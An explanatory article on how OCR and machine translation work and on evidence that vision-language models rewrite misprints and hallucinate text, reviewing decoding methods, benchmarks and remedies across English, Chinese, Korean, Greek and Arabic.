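# Reliability of optical character recognition and machine translation by large language models

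## How text recognition and translation systems produce their output

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can search, copy and edit. Machine translation turns text from one language into another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, date the first efforts to read print by machine to the 1910s; by the 1950s dedicated devices were comparing printed characters with stored templates. OCR and translation software had little in common for most of their history, but now the same kind of program does both. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can transcribe a photographed page or translate a German contract into English.

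Large language models often produce better results than older systems, but their mistakes are harder to notice. When older software misread a word, it tended to produce a visible error, such as "c1ause" for "clause". A language model is more likely to substitute a real word, because it builds its output differently.

### Conventional OCR

A conventional OCR program works in stages. A detection network finds the text on the page and draws a box around each line. The program crops each line, and a second network, the recogniser, converts the crop into characters. Tesseract, docTR and the PP-OCR models in the PaddleOCR toolkit all chain detection and recognition. They return coordinates along with the text, so a user can trace each word back to its place on the page.

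*An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) describes CRNN, a recogniser design that is still in use. The program first scales the image to a fixed height. Convolutional layers, which respond to strokes and shapes in small areas, then turn the image into a row of narrow vertical slices, each described by a list of numbers. A recurrent network runs along the row in both directions, so its estimate for each slice also depends on the slices on either side. This helps with wide letters, which span several slices, and with lookalikes such as "i" and "l", which are easier to tell apart when the network can compare their heights. For every slice, the network outputs a probability for each character in the alphabet.

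There are usually more slices than characters. An "m" may cover six slices, and the gap after it two more. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, solved this problem, originally for speech, by adding a blank symbol to the alphabet that means "no character here". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels every slice with a character or a blank, then merges runs of the same symbol and deletes the blanks. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the slice labels `--hh-e-l-ll-oo--` become "hello". The blank between the two groups of "l" keeps them from merging into one letter.

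In symbols, let $x$ be the image of the line, $T$ the number of slices, $\pi$ one possible labelling of all the slices, and $B$ the operation of merging repeats and deleting blanks. Then the probability of a labelling, and of a finished text $l$, are

$$p(\pi \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t \mid x), \qquad p(l \mid x) = \sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=l} p(\pi \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every labelling that collapses to the same text. A common shortcut is to take the most probable symbol at each slice and apply $B$ to the result.

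Each factor in the first formula depends only on the image, not on anything the program has already written. Graves and colleagues ensured this by allowing no connections from the output layer back into the network, so the character chosen at slice 39 has no effect on the choice at slice 40. The output also cannot contain more characters than the line has slices.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images. Li and colleagues describe a VLM as having three parts. A vision encoder divides the page into patches and converts them into "visual tokens", which are lists of numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, maps these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates text one token at a time. A text token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one.

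At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, often simply the most probable, and appends it to the text. The lengthened text is then part of the input for the next step, and the process runs until the model generates a marker that ends the output. If $x$ is now the whole page and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the transcription, the probability of the transcription is

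$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything written before token $t$. That extra term is the main difference from CTC. It lets the model use a whole paragraph of context to resolve a smudged letter. It also means that the text so far can push the model towards a word that is not on the page.

The procedure does not tie each token to a place in the image or fix how many tokens there should be. VLMs commonly output Markdown, HTML or LaTeX, and Li and colleagues note that such output generally does not record which part of the image each element came from. Some systems limit the problem by running a layout detector first and giving the VLM one region at a time. Earlier vision encoders also worked on images only 224 to 384 pixels across, which is too coarse for small print. Newer designs process pages at their original resolution or in tiles.

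### Translation networks and language models that translate

The same formula describes machine translation, with $x$ as the source text and $y$ as the translation. It also describes conventional neural machine translation (NMT), the standard approach before LLMs. NMT uses an encoder-decoder network trained only to translate, on sentences paired with their translations. The encoder converts the source sentence into a set of vectors, from which the decoder writes the translation token by token.

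Both kinds of network now rely on attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the available inputs, so that positions with more weight contribute more to the next token. Each layer of an NMT decoder has two separate attention steps, one over the translation so far and another, with its own total weight, over only the encoder's representation of the source.

A general language model has no separate encoder. The user's instruction, the source text and the growing translation form one long sequence, and a single attention step covers all of it. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2023) lists advantages of this arrangement, chiefly that the model can learn from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than translated sentence pairs. Such a model can also produce text that isn't a translation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), of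 the commercial translation provider Language Weaver, found explanations, refusals and fluent additions in LLM output. The additions they were used to seeing from neural machine translation (NMT) systems were mostly repetition and gibberish, which are much easier to detect.

### How a decoder comes to lean on its own output

A token-by-token decoder chooses each token using the input $x$ (the page or source text) and the text it has already generated. Often either is enough on its own. For example, a model can predict "America" after "the United States of" without the page. A model's language prior is the probability it assigns to text before taking the input into account. The prior and the input usually agree, but errors arise when they disagree and the prior carries more weight.

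One possible cause is that a language model divides its attention between the source and the output it has already written, so the source's share shrinks as the output grows. Suppose the source has $N$ tokens and the model has written $i$ tokens. If attention were spread evenly, each source token would receive $1/N$ of it in an encoder-decoder network but only $1/(N+i)$ in a language model. With a 500-token source, the share in the language model would halve by the time it had written 500 tokens. Fu and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on how strongly a change in the source can affect the attention layer's output, and the bound is lower for the language model. They call the effect attention degeneration.

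The derivation assumes that every position is equally likely to receive attention, but trained networks do not behave this way. A network can put nearly all its weight on the one relevant source word, however long the text has become. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect the source's influence to weaken as the text grows, but measurements are needed to establish whether it does.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a translation network relies on the source text and how much on its own earlier output. Their method divides each prediction among the source tokens and the earlier output tokens, in shares that add up to one. The source's share fell as the translation went on. This is not necessarily a problem, since a longer beginning leaves less doubt about which source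 words remain to be translated. More worryingly, when they replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the false start was a single token long. However, networks trained on more data relied on the source more.

Another explanation is that a decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens at each step of training, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it receives its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. *Handwritten Text Recognition for Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes it in a recogniser for handwritten paragraphs and addresses it by feeding the network more of its own output as training proceeds. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found that exposure bias was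 partly responsible for invented content when NMT systems translated unfamiliar kinds of text. A training method that avoids the bias reduced the problem.

VLMs similarly rely less on the image as their output gets longer. *IKOD* (2025) tracked eight VLMs and found that the share of attention going to the image fell by 53% to 80% between the start and end of the output in seven of them, and by 26% in the eighth. Attention is only an indirect sign of influence, but *CRoPS* (2026) tests influence more directly by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image, and finds that the difference shrinks greatly as the text gets longer. On reasoning tasks, *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens.

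It is not clear how far these results apply to OCR. A model describing a photograph or working through a problem needs the image less as it goes on, but a model transcribing a page needs it as much for the last line as for the first. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studies transcription directly and looks for "OCR heads", which are individual attention units that attend most strongly to the image patches showing the text being written. If a few of these units work reliably, a fall in average attention to the image across the whole network may matter little.

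### A difference of degree

Neural machine translation (NMT) already generates each token from its own earlier output, so it is wrong to say that conventional translation systems rely on the source while language models rely on learned expectations about language. This distinction is more accurate for OCR, though conventional OCR also uses language priors.

Some corrections are deliberate. Shi and colleagues gave their recogniser an optional dictionary mode, which replaces its unconstrained reading of a word with the most probable dictionary entry within a set number of letter changes. They tested it with a 50,000-word spell-checking dictionary. Like a language model, such a mode can turn a printed misspelling into the correct word. Developers of handwriting recognisers often add a separate statistical model of letter or word sequences. *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition*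 (2022) explains that this model finds and corrects improbable sequences.

Recognisers also learn letter patterns that nobody programmed into them. Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, trained a CTC recogniser on sentences from two English novels and tested it on sentences from a third. They then shuffled the letters of the test sentences and rendered them in the same fonts. A recogniser that used shapes alone should have done equally well on both sets. In one font, the share of wrong characters rose from 0.5% to 2.9%; in two others the rise was smaller. CTC keeps chosen characters from influencing one another, but the recurrent layers still receive information from neighbouring slices and can learn which shapes tend to occur together. The benefit of context levelled off at about five characters.

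*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional OCR systems as having essentially no language prior. That is slightly too strong given the shuffled-letter result, but their prior reaches only five characters, while a VLM's extends over everything it has written.

Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, found that nine specialised recognisers of English words in photographs, including CTC designs, were all 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate on rare words with rare letter combinations than on moderately rare words. Of the remedies Zhang tried, only switching from token-by-token decoding to CTC produced a gain distinguishable from statistical noise. It improved accuracy by 2.5 points, closing about a quarter of the gap.

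Some VLMs are exceptions too. *DODO* (2026), for example, fills in many tokens of a block at once. Its developers reason that a page has only one correct transcription, so there is little need to write it strictly from left to right.

### Systems in use in late 2026

All of these designs are in use. Among conventional toolkits, Tesseract and docTR are still widely used, and PP-OCRv6, released in June 2026, has at most 34.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). VLMs built for documents, such as HunyuanOCR-1.5 and DeepSeek-OCR-2, have one to a few billion parameters. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and MinerU2.5-Pro combine layout analysis with a small VLM. General-purpose models such as GPT-6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 transcribe pages on request, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Mistral sell OCR as a service. Li and colleagues report that the specialised and combined systems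 they compare score 93.26 to 96.91 on OmniDocBench, a test of page transcription, and that general-purpose VLMs score 83.76 to 93.70.

Translation systems adopted LLMs quickly. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that most entrants in the field's main annual competition already used an LLM somewhere in their system, and that a general-purpose LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won in nine of eleven language pairs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin et al., 2026) describes an entry in which an LLM drafts a series of candidate translations and LLM judges compare them in pairs to choose the best.

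*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared general LLMs, LLMs specialised for translation and commercial translation services. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 94.09 out of 100 when allowed to reason before answering, while the team's own 30-billion-parameter model averaged 88.50 and Microsoft Translator averaged 71.09. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two models doing the scoring, so its first place deserves some caution. With a different judge, it scored slightly below Claude Opus 5.5, but the top LLMs still beat Microsoft Translator by more than ten points.

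### Kinds of error and how to count them

Output is faithful when it has the content of the source, with nothing added, dropped or altered. Faithful output can still be untrue, since a faithful transcription of a misdated letter keeps the wrong date. Li and colleagues define OCR in terms of faithfulness, saying that the output should be complete and that every element of it should be verifiable against the image.

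Hallucination is output content that the page or source text does not support. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) notes that chatbot research uses the word more loosely, for false or misleading answers presented as fact. Rewriting is the replacement of legible but unlikely text with a likelier form. Lee and colleagues give the example of a page with the misprint "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem". The page does not support that word either, but rewriting is a separate category because the model changed text that was clearly printed. Omission is source content that is missing from the output without any sign of the gap.

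The usual measures of OCR accuracy start from the smallest number of changes that would turn the output into the correct text. With $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and a correct text of length $N$, the error rate is

$$\frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

The character error rate (CER) measures errors in characters, and the word error rate (WER) measures them in words. *OCR4all* (2019) cites CERs of around 2%, or about one wrong character in fifty, for conventional recognisers that researchers had trained individually on very early printed books.

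Take a delivery note with the printed line "Recieved 40 boxes of nails", misspelling included. It has 26 characters, counting spaces, and five words.

| Output | Error | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recieved 40 boxcs of nails | misread letter | 1/26 = 3.8% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Recieved 46 boxes of nails | misread digit | 1/26 = 3.8% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Received 40 boxes of nails | rewriting | 2/26 = 7.7% | 1/5 = 20% |
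| Recieved 40 boxes of steel nails | hallucination | 6/26 = 23.1% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Recieved 40 boxes | omission | 9/26 = 34.6% | 2/5 = 40% |

"Boxcs" and "46" score the same, although any proofreader would catch "Boxcs" but would need the delivery note to catch "46". The character error rate (CER) penalizes the corrected spelling twice as much as the wrong quantity. Both rates can also exceed 100%, because a system can insert any amount of text.

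Translation has no close equivalent, because a sentence has many good translations and a different wording is not an error. Translation evaluators mark individual errors by type and severity, or give an overall score.

Even in OCR, the rates depend on what counts as the correct text. If the person who prepared the reference had corrected "Recieved" to "Received", an output that kept the misspelling would count as wrong and one that fixed it would count as perfect. Lee and colleagues avoid this by altering the text themselves, rendering it as a page, and using that exact text as the reference.

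## Rewriting of clearly printed text

A misprint such as "prbolem" can be read without guesswork, unlike a smudged word, and a careful typist would copy it unchanged. To measure how often vision-language models (VLMs) correct such misprints instead, researchers print pages with deliberate errors and count how many remain in the transcription.

### How an expected word can outweigh a printed one

Two things bear on which word a page shows: how well each candidate fits the pixels, and how common each candidate is in text of that kind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, multiplies the two. For candidate words $a$ and $b$ and an image $x$,

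$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)} \times \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

Let $a$ be "problem" and $b$ be "prbolem". Suppose the pixels favour "prbolem" by 50 to 1, but the language prior favours "problem" by 10,000 to 1. The product is $\frac{1}{50} \times 10{,}000 = 200$, so "problem" is 200 times as likely as "prbolem" despite the pixel evidence.

The numbers are invented, and real models do not compute this explicitly. A VLM produces one probability for each possible next token, and nobody can separate that probability into the two factors. Training could still lead to something similar, because misprints are rare in most text and a model that corrects them loses very little accuracy.

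The rule also predicts that a model is more likely to preserve a misprint when the visual evidence is clearer. If the pixels favoured "prbolem" by a million to 1, the overall odds would favour it by 100 to 1. Rewriting should therefore be more common when the model receives a coarser image. It should also be more common when the printed string is close to a real word, because a random string such as "xkpmewqi" has no similar, likely word to be rewritten into.

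Random strings can still cause errors because they lack the context that helps a model identify doubtful letters in ordinary text. This is different from a model replacing clearly printed text with more likely text. Most of the experiments measure some mixture of these two effects.

### FaithC4

Lee and colleagues built a test set, FaithC4, from 1,455 web texts (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), each filling one page of 9-point type. They altered about 5% of the characters in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Chinese has no scrambled version because it does not put spaces between words. Look-alike substitution swaps in similar letters, giving "stsndord". Random substitution replaces the whole word with arbitrary letters. They had 15 systems extract the text, using a prompt that did not mention errors, and compared each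 system's word error rate (WER) on the altered pages with its rate on the unaltered pages.

On the English pages, WER rose by at most 0.72 percentage points for the two conventional systems, Tesseract and docTR, by 0.10 to 3.42 points for five VLMs specialised for OCR, and by up to 6.90 points for eight general-purpose VLMs. The classes overlapped considerably. The largest increase was 0.84 points for MinerU2.5-Pro, a specialised VLM, and 0.23 points for Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose VLM. Gemini-3-Flash's largest increase was smaller than that of either conventional system. Model size had no consistent effect. In two families of Qwen models, the increase was smallest at 2 billion parameters and did not grow steadily with size in the larger models.

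Lee and colleagues report the same order of classes in all three languages, but the Chinese results fit it poorly. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose VLM, did no worse on altered Chinese text than on the original, while Tesseract's character error rate rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Most general-purpose VLMs lost more in Korean than in English. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, lost 4.2 points on average in Korean, compared with 1.5 in English.

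Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on altered words by what the model wrote instead, which WER does not measure. Some outputs restored the original word, the clearest sign of rewriting, and others were near misses or unrelated words. Here are the results for seven of the systems on scrambled English words.

| System | Rise in WER (points) | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restore the original word | Unaltered words misread: original page → scrambled page |
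|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16% | 0.37% → 0.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 3.37% | 24% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.31 | 3.95% | 31% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 3.42 | 4.81% | 59% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

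The fourth column shows shares of errors. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of altered words, but their categories contain only errors and add up to 100%. About 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors were restorations, and its error rate on scrambled words was 4.8%, so it restored roughly 3% of those words. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4-mini restored fewer than 1%.

Restoring the original word is also imperfect evidence of a language prior. In an earlier experiment on 1,706 documents, Lee and colleagues found that about 15% of Tesseract's errors on look-alike letters in scientific papers gave back the original word. This can happen by accident, since a system that confuses "o" with "a" will sometimes undo a substitution of "o" for "a". Such confusions do not undo scrambling, and Tesseract's errors on scrambled words almost never gave back the original. Qwen3-VL-235B restored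 the original in 69% of its errors on scrambled words in the same papers and 80% of its errors on look-alikes, but in fewer than 1% of its errors on random strings.

The last column of the table shows errors on unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B made these errors 7.3 times as often when other words on the page were scrambled. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few corrupted words can cause errors in the rest of a transcription. A plausible mechanism is that a VLM's own output, including any odd strings, becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. But their next experiment shows why the size of the effect is in doubt.

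### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues looked at the layers of Qwen3-VL-4B to find out where rewriting arises. They highlighted in yellow one word on each of 500 English pages and prompted the model to return only that word. They did this for the original pages and for each kind of alteration.

The model has 36 layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues compared each layer's lists for the altered page with those for the original page, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The score stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12, then fell, and in the last layer it was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random strings. The image patches showing a scrambled word also received up to 2.1 times as much attention as those showing the original, so inattention is an unlikely cause of the rewriting.

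The model restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of look-alikes but for no random strings, as the Bayesian account predicts. Of the 20 restored scrambled words, 19 were in the quarter of cases with the highest last-layer similarity. Lee and colleagues infer that the model rewrites a word when the altered word's internal representation stays close to the original's.

The inference may reverse cause and effect. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so a model about to write "problem" will be in much the same state whether the page shows "problem" or "prbolem". A more convincing test would alter the representation in an earlier layer and check whether the output changed.

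The model also restored shorter words more often. It restored 18 of 208 scrambled words of four to six letters, 2 of 63 with seven letters, and none of 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff, but with so few cases, a true rate of up to about 2% for the longer words is compatible with the data. The result may also be specific to scrambling, which moves more letters in a long word than in a short one. If only one letter changes, a long word keeps more of its shape, and the model could restore long words more often than short ones.

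Some of the wrong answers, about 4% of the total, were other words from the page. In an article on disruptive innovation, the model answered "innovation" when the highlighted word was an altered "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues treat these errors as a more extreme result of the same mechanism. However, 2.8% of answers were wrong in this or a similar way even when the highlighted word was unaltered, so many of these errors may just be failures to find the highlight.

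The probe also gives reason to doubt that errors spread as much as the table suggests. When asked for a single word, Qwen3-VL-4B failed to reproduce 31% of the scrambled words, but according to the table it misread only 4% of them in full transcriptions. Scrambled words made up 7.3% of each page, so a 4% failure rate would add only 0.3 points to WER, and the other three points of the rise would have to come from unaltered words. A 31% failure rate would add 2.3 points, which is most of the rise, even if no errors spread. The two tasks may well have different error rates. But if the scoring attributed some errors on scrambled words to their neighbours, the table overstates how much errors spread and understates how often the model rewrote scrambled words.

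### A single wrong letter

Real misprints usually involve a single letter, and models do much worse on tests with errors of that kind. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), the technical report for a one-billion-parameter OCR model, introduced CHAOS-Bench, a test made from pages of academic papers. On each page, the developers changed one character in two or three words to make them meaningless. The score is the average share of those altered words that the transcription keeps as printed. HunyuanOCR-1.5 scored 14.2%, the best of the models its developers compared.

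*MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own model preserved 17.9% of misprints, compared with 3.0% for dots.ocr and about 6% for each of GLM-OCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, DeepSeek-OCR-2 and MinerU2.5-Pro. The other five are some of the most accurate document readers available.

This is hard to reconcile with FaithC4, where MinerU2.5-Pro misread about 1% of scrambled words. The difference may arise partly because a word with one wrong letter looks almost the same as the original, so the image provides little evidence against the correct spelling. The number of errors may also matter. After a model has copied twenty scrambled words on a page, its own output makes another more likely, whereas two or three misprints on an otherwise clean page remain unlikely given the surrounding text. No published experiment separates these explanations. The CHAOS-Bench comparison also doesn't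 include a conventional recogniser, so it can't show how many of these misprints a system with a much weaker prior would have kept.

All these tests also leave numbers unchanged. FaithC4 alters only words made entirely of letters. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses 3,564 words with one changed letter on 1,000 pages, and leaves numbers, formulas, tables and headings as they were. The tests therefore do not measure whether a VLM would replace an improbable but clearly printed amount with a more likely one, which matters more than spelling in an invoice or a lab report.

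### Fewer visual tokens, more reliance on context

If coarse images make rewriting more likely, so should using fewer visual tokens. DeepSeek-OCR is convenient for testing this because it can represent a page with 64 (in its Tiny mode) to 400 visual tokens. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) took the text of 112 English pages, altered it in several ways, and rendered both the original and the altered text as images. In one version, they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "published" with "breadboxed" and "the Speaker" with "the Squeaker". In others, they swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in 10% of the words. The last version consisted entirely of random strings in mixed upper and lower case.

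Their measure is precision, the percentage of the output that matches the page.

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

Each mode uses more visual tokens than the one to its left, and every kind of alteration lowers the score less as the number of tokens grows. Absurd sentences lowered the score by 11 points in Tiny mode and by less than one in Base mode. Some of the errors are plainly rewriting. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", and it changed "rebound", a real word in an odd place, to "rebroadcast".

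Liang and colleagues' strongest claim, based on the random strings, is that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination" and not from visual recognition. This overstates the result, because the 88% precision on ordinary pages reflects text that matches the page, and using context to arrive at the right word is not hallucination. The random pages do show that 64 visual tokens hold too little detail to identify most letters without context. But random strings are also harder to transcribe for reasons unrelated to expectations about English, partly because an isolated "s" and "S" differ mainly in size and a random string usually takes more tokens to write than a word does.

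Liang and colleagues ran eleven other systems on the original text and the random strings. The nine end-to-end models, which convert a page image directly to text, scored 94% to 99% on the original text and 38% to 80% on the random strings. The conventional pipeline PP-OCRv5 fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the strings were legible to a recogniser that reads one line at a time.

The other pipeline, MinerU, scored 3.7%. It scored only 8.9% even on ordinary text, because its detector treated the whole page as a single text box. Its result is therefore not evidence about language priors, but it shows that an unreliable first stage makes the whole pipeline unreliable, although a user would notice a failure this severe.

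Liu and colleagues varied image resolution instead and found the same pattern. They compared ordinary text with text whose characters they had shuffled. As they shrank the images from 1,288 pixels to 448, the accuracy gap between the two grew from 3.6 to 31.0 points for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. They also trained two versions of their own vision encoder, one of which had to reconstruct the page image as well as support transcription. At the lowest resolution, the reconstruction training cut the gap from 29.3 to 15.3 points. This is good evidence for the visual half of the Bayesian account, because the training targeted the visual side and roughly halved the dependence on context. Liu and colleagues caution that shuffled text is also unlike anything in a model's training data and may interact with how the model divides text into tokens.

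### Ancient Greek and Arabic

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern holds outside modern, well-resourced languages. They compared five VLMs with Tesseract and Kraken, a recogniser popular with historians, on scans of printed Ancient Greek editions and Arabic books. The Kraken models had been trained on material from the same collections.

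Neither the vision-language models (VLMs) nor the conventional OCR systems, Kraken and Tesseract, were consistently more accurate overall. Kraken and the VLM LightOnOCR-1B tied on Greek with a median character error rate (CER) of 4.1%, while Tesseract did worse than most of the VLMs in Greek and all of them in Arabic. The VLMs' misreadings were more often real words. Among Greek misreadings that changed the letters of a word, 27% were real words for the VLMs, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic the figures were 45%, 22% and 34%. The VLMs' errors were also spread over more lines. Kraken got 53% of Greek lines exactly right and LightOnOCR-1B got 27%, despite their equal CER.

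For the controlled part of the study, Karamolegkou and colleagues rendered new pages from altered text. One set had the words of each sentence in random order, and another had the letters of each sentence redistributed at random among its words. The median rise in CER from shuffling words was at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic for any VLM. Shuffling letters raised the VLMs' CER by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, but raised that of the two conventional systems by only 3 to 6 points in each language.

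Expectations about spelling therefore seem to matter more than expectations about sentence structure. DeepSeek-OCR's trouble with absurd sentences is a partial exception, though it was serious only in the most compressed modes. Conventional recognisers also learn letter patterns, as the losses of Tesseract and Kraken illustrate. Since pages of fully rearranged letters contain few strings close to a real word, most of these errors probably reflect the loss of helpful context. Karamolegkou and colleagues say that their results are consistent with rewriting but could also come from greater sensitivity to unfamiliar character sequences.

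They therefore looked for a more direct sign of the prior, a quantity they call image gain. After a model has transcribed a page, they compute the probability of each token it wrote twice, once with the image and once without. With $x$ for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the text written before token $y_t$,

$$\text{gain}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q).$$

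A gain of 0 means that the token was just as probable without the image. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2.3 means that the image made it ten times as probable.

If the language prior causes a model to write the wrong word, that word should have a low gain, because the model would have considered it likely anyway. But a correct word that is easy to predict also has a low gain, so a low gain alone is weak evidence that the prior caused an error. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore compared whole-word substitutions with errors within a word, such as a wrong accent, on the same page.

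In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B behaved as the explanation predicts. Its wrong words had lower gain than its small slips, with a median of only 0.17, so the image had barely made them more likely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, wrong words instead had higher gain than small slips. Their median was 1.97, so the image made them about seven times as probable, which suggests misreading rather than guessing from context. A smaller Qwen model showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error. In Arabic, the medians for wrong words were lower in all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues did not test this for significance. A fluent wrong word can come from the prior in one model and from poor vision in another, and readers cannot tell which from the transcription alone.

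### Remedies that work in one script and fail in the other

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two decoding methods on the scanned pages, both meant to weaken the model's prior without retraining. Both run the model twice at each step and use the difference between the two sets of token scores. If a strong prior were the only problem, weakening it should help everywhere.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the scores for the clean image with the scores for a noisy copy, and favours tokens that do better with the clean one. M3ID compares the scores with and without the image. If $\ell_{\text{image}}$ and $\ell_{\text{text}}$ are those scores, M3ID chooses the next token from

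$$(1 + w_t)\,\ell_{\text{image}} - w_t\,\ell_{\text{text}}, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5,\; e^{0.02t} - 1).$$

The weight $w_t$ starts near zero and reaches its limit of 0.5 after about 20 tokens, so that it counteracts the prior more strongly as the output gets longer.

A cruder remedy, the script mask, bars any token containing characters outside the expected alphabet. The table shows how each remedy changed the median CER of two general-purpose models, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

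| Script and model | M3ID | VCD | Script mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06 | +0.25 | +74.7 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73 | +0.13 | +62.1 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | +7.76 | −2.95 | +0.09 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.91 | −0.50 | +0.11 |

M3ID improved results in Greek but made them considerably worse in Arabic. VCD improved results in Arabic and made no significant difference to these models in Greek, although it made olmOCR-2-7B's Greek worse. A text-only correction step also improved most systems in one script and worsened most in the other.

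The script mask may have failed in Greek partly because it left Qwen3-VL-2B with only 769 permitted tokens, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. With so few tokens, the model may have had to spell out words in pieces it rarely uses. But vocabulary size cannot be the only factor, because the mask also raised DeepSeek-OCR's CER in Arabic by 79 points, even though it permitted 3,426 tokens.

The M3ID result is more informative. Subtracting the text-only scores removes the prior's correct predictions as well as its wrong ones, and whether that helps depends on which are more common. In Arabic, the correct predictions evidently mattered more for these two models. Anyone who wants to use such a method would have to test it first on their own model and documents.

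### How much the language prior explains

There is strong evidence that VLMs rewrite text. They turn scrambled words back into the originals, which Tesseract almost never does, but they rarely if ever do this with random strings. Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of typos and told the model not to fix anything. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it cut the rise in WER on scrambled pages from 2.0 points to 1.1. The prompt did not change the image, so at least some of the errors were not failures of vision. However, the warning also raised WER on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Turning on the model's reasoning mode brought little or no further benefit.

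*LinguDistill* (2026) came close to changing the prior directly, by restoring language skills that a model loses when its developers adapt it to images. After the treatment, the model's score on meaningless letter strings fell from 46 to 39 out of 50, while its score on ordinary printed text fell only from 48 to 47. A stronger prior should have this kind of effect. However, the test was small, and the treated model also did worse at answering questions about documents, so it may have become worse at using images in general.

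Other results can be explained without the prior overriding the printed text. Lee and colleagues tested systems on 150 real documents containing Amazon product codes, which are meaningless strings of ten letters and digits. Qwen3-VL-4B, working directly from the images, scored 35% on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong codes. When docTR transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the score was 96%. Product codes don't resemble real words, so rewriting can hardly explain the gap. The comparison is also uneven, because Qwen3-VL-4B had to both read the pages and find the codes on its own.

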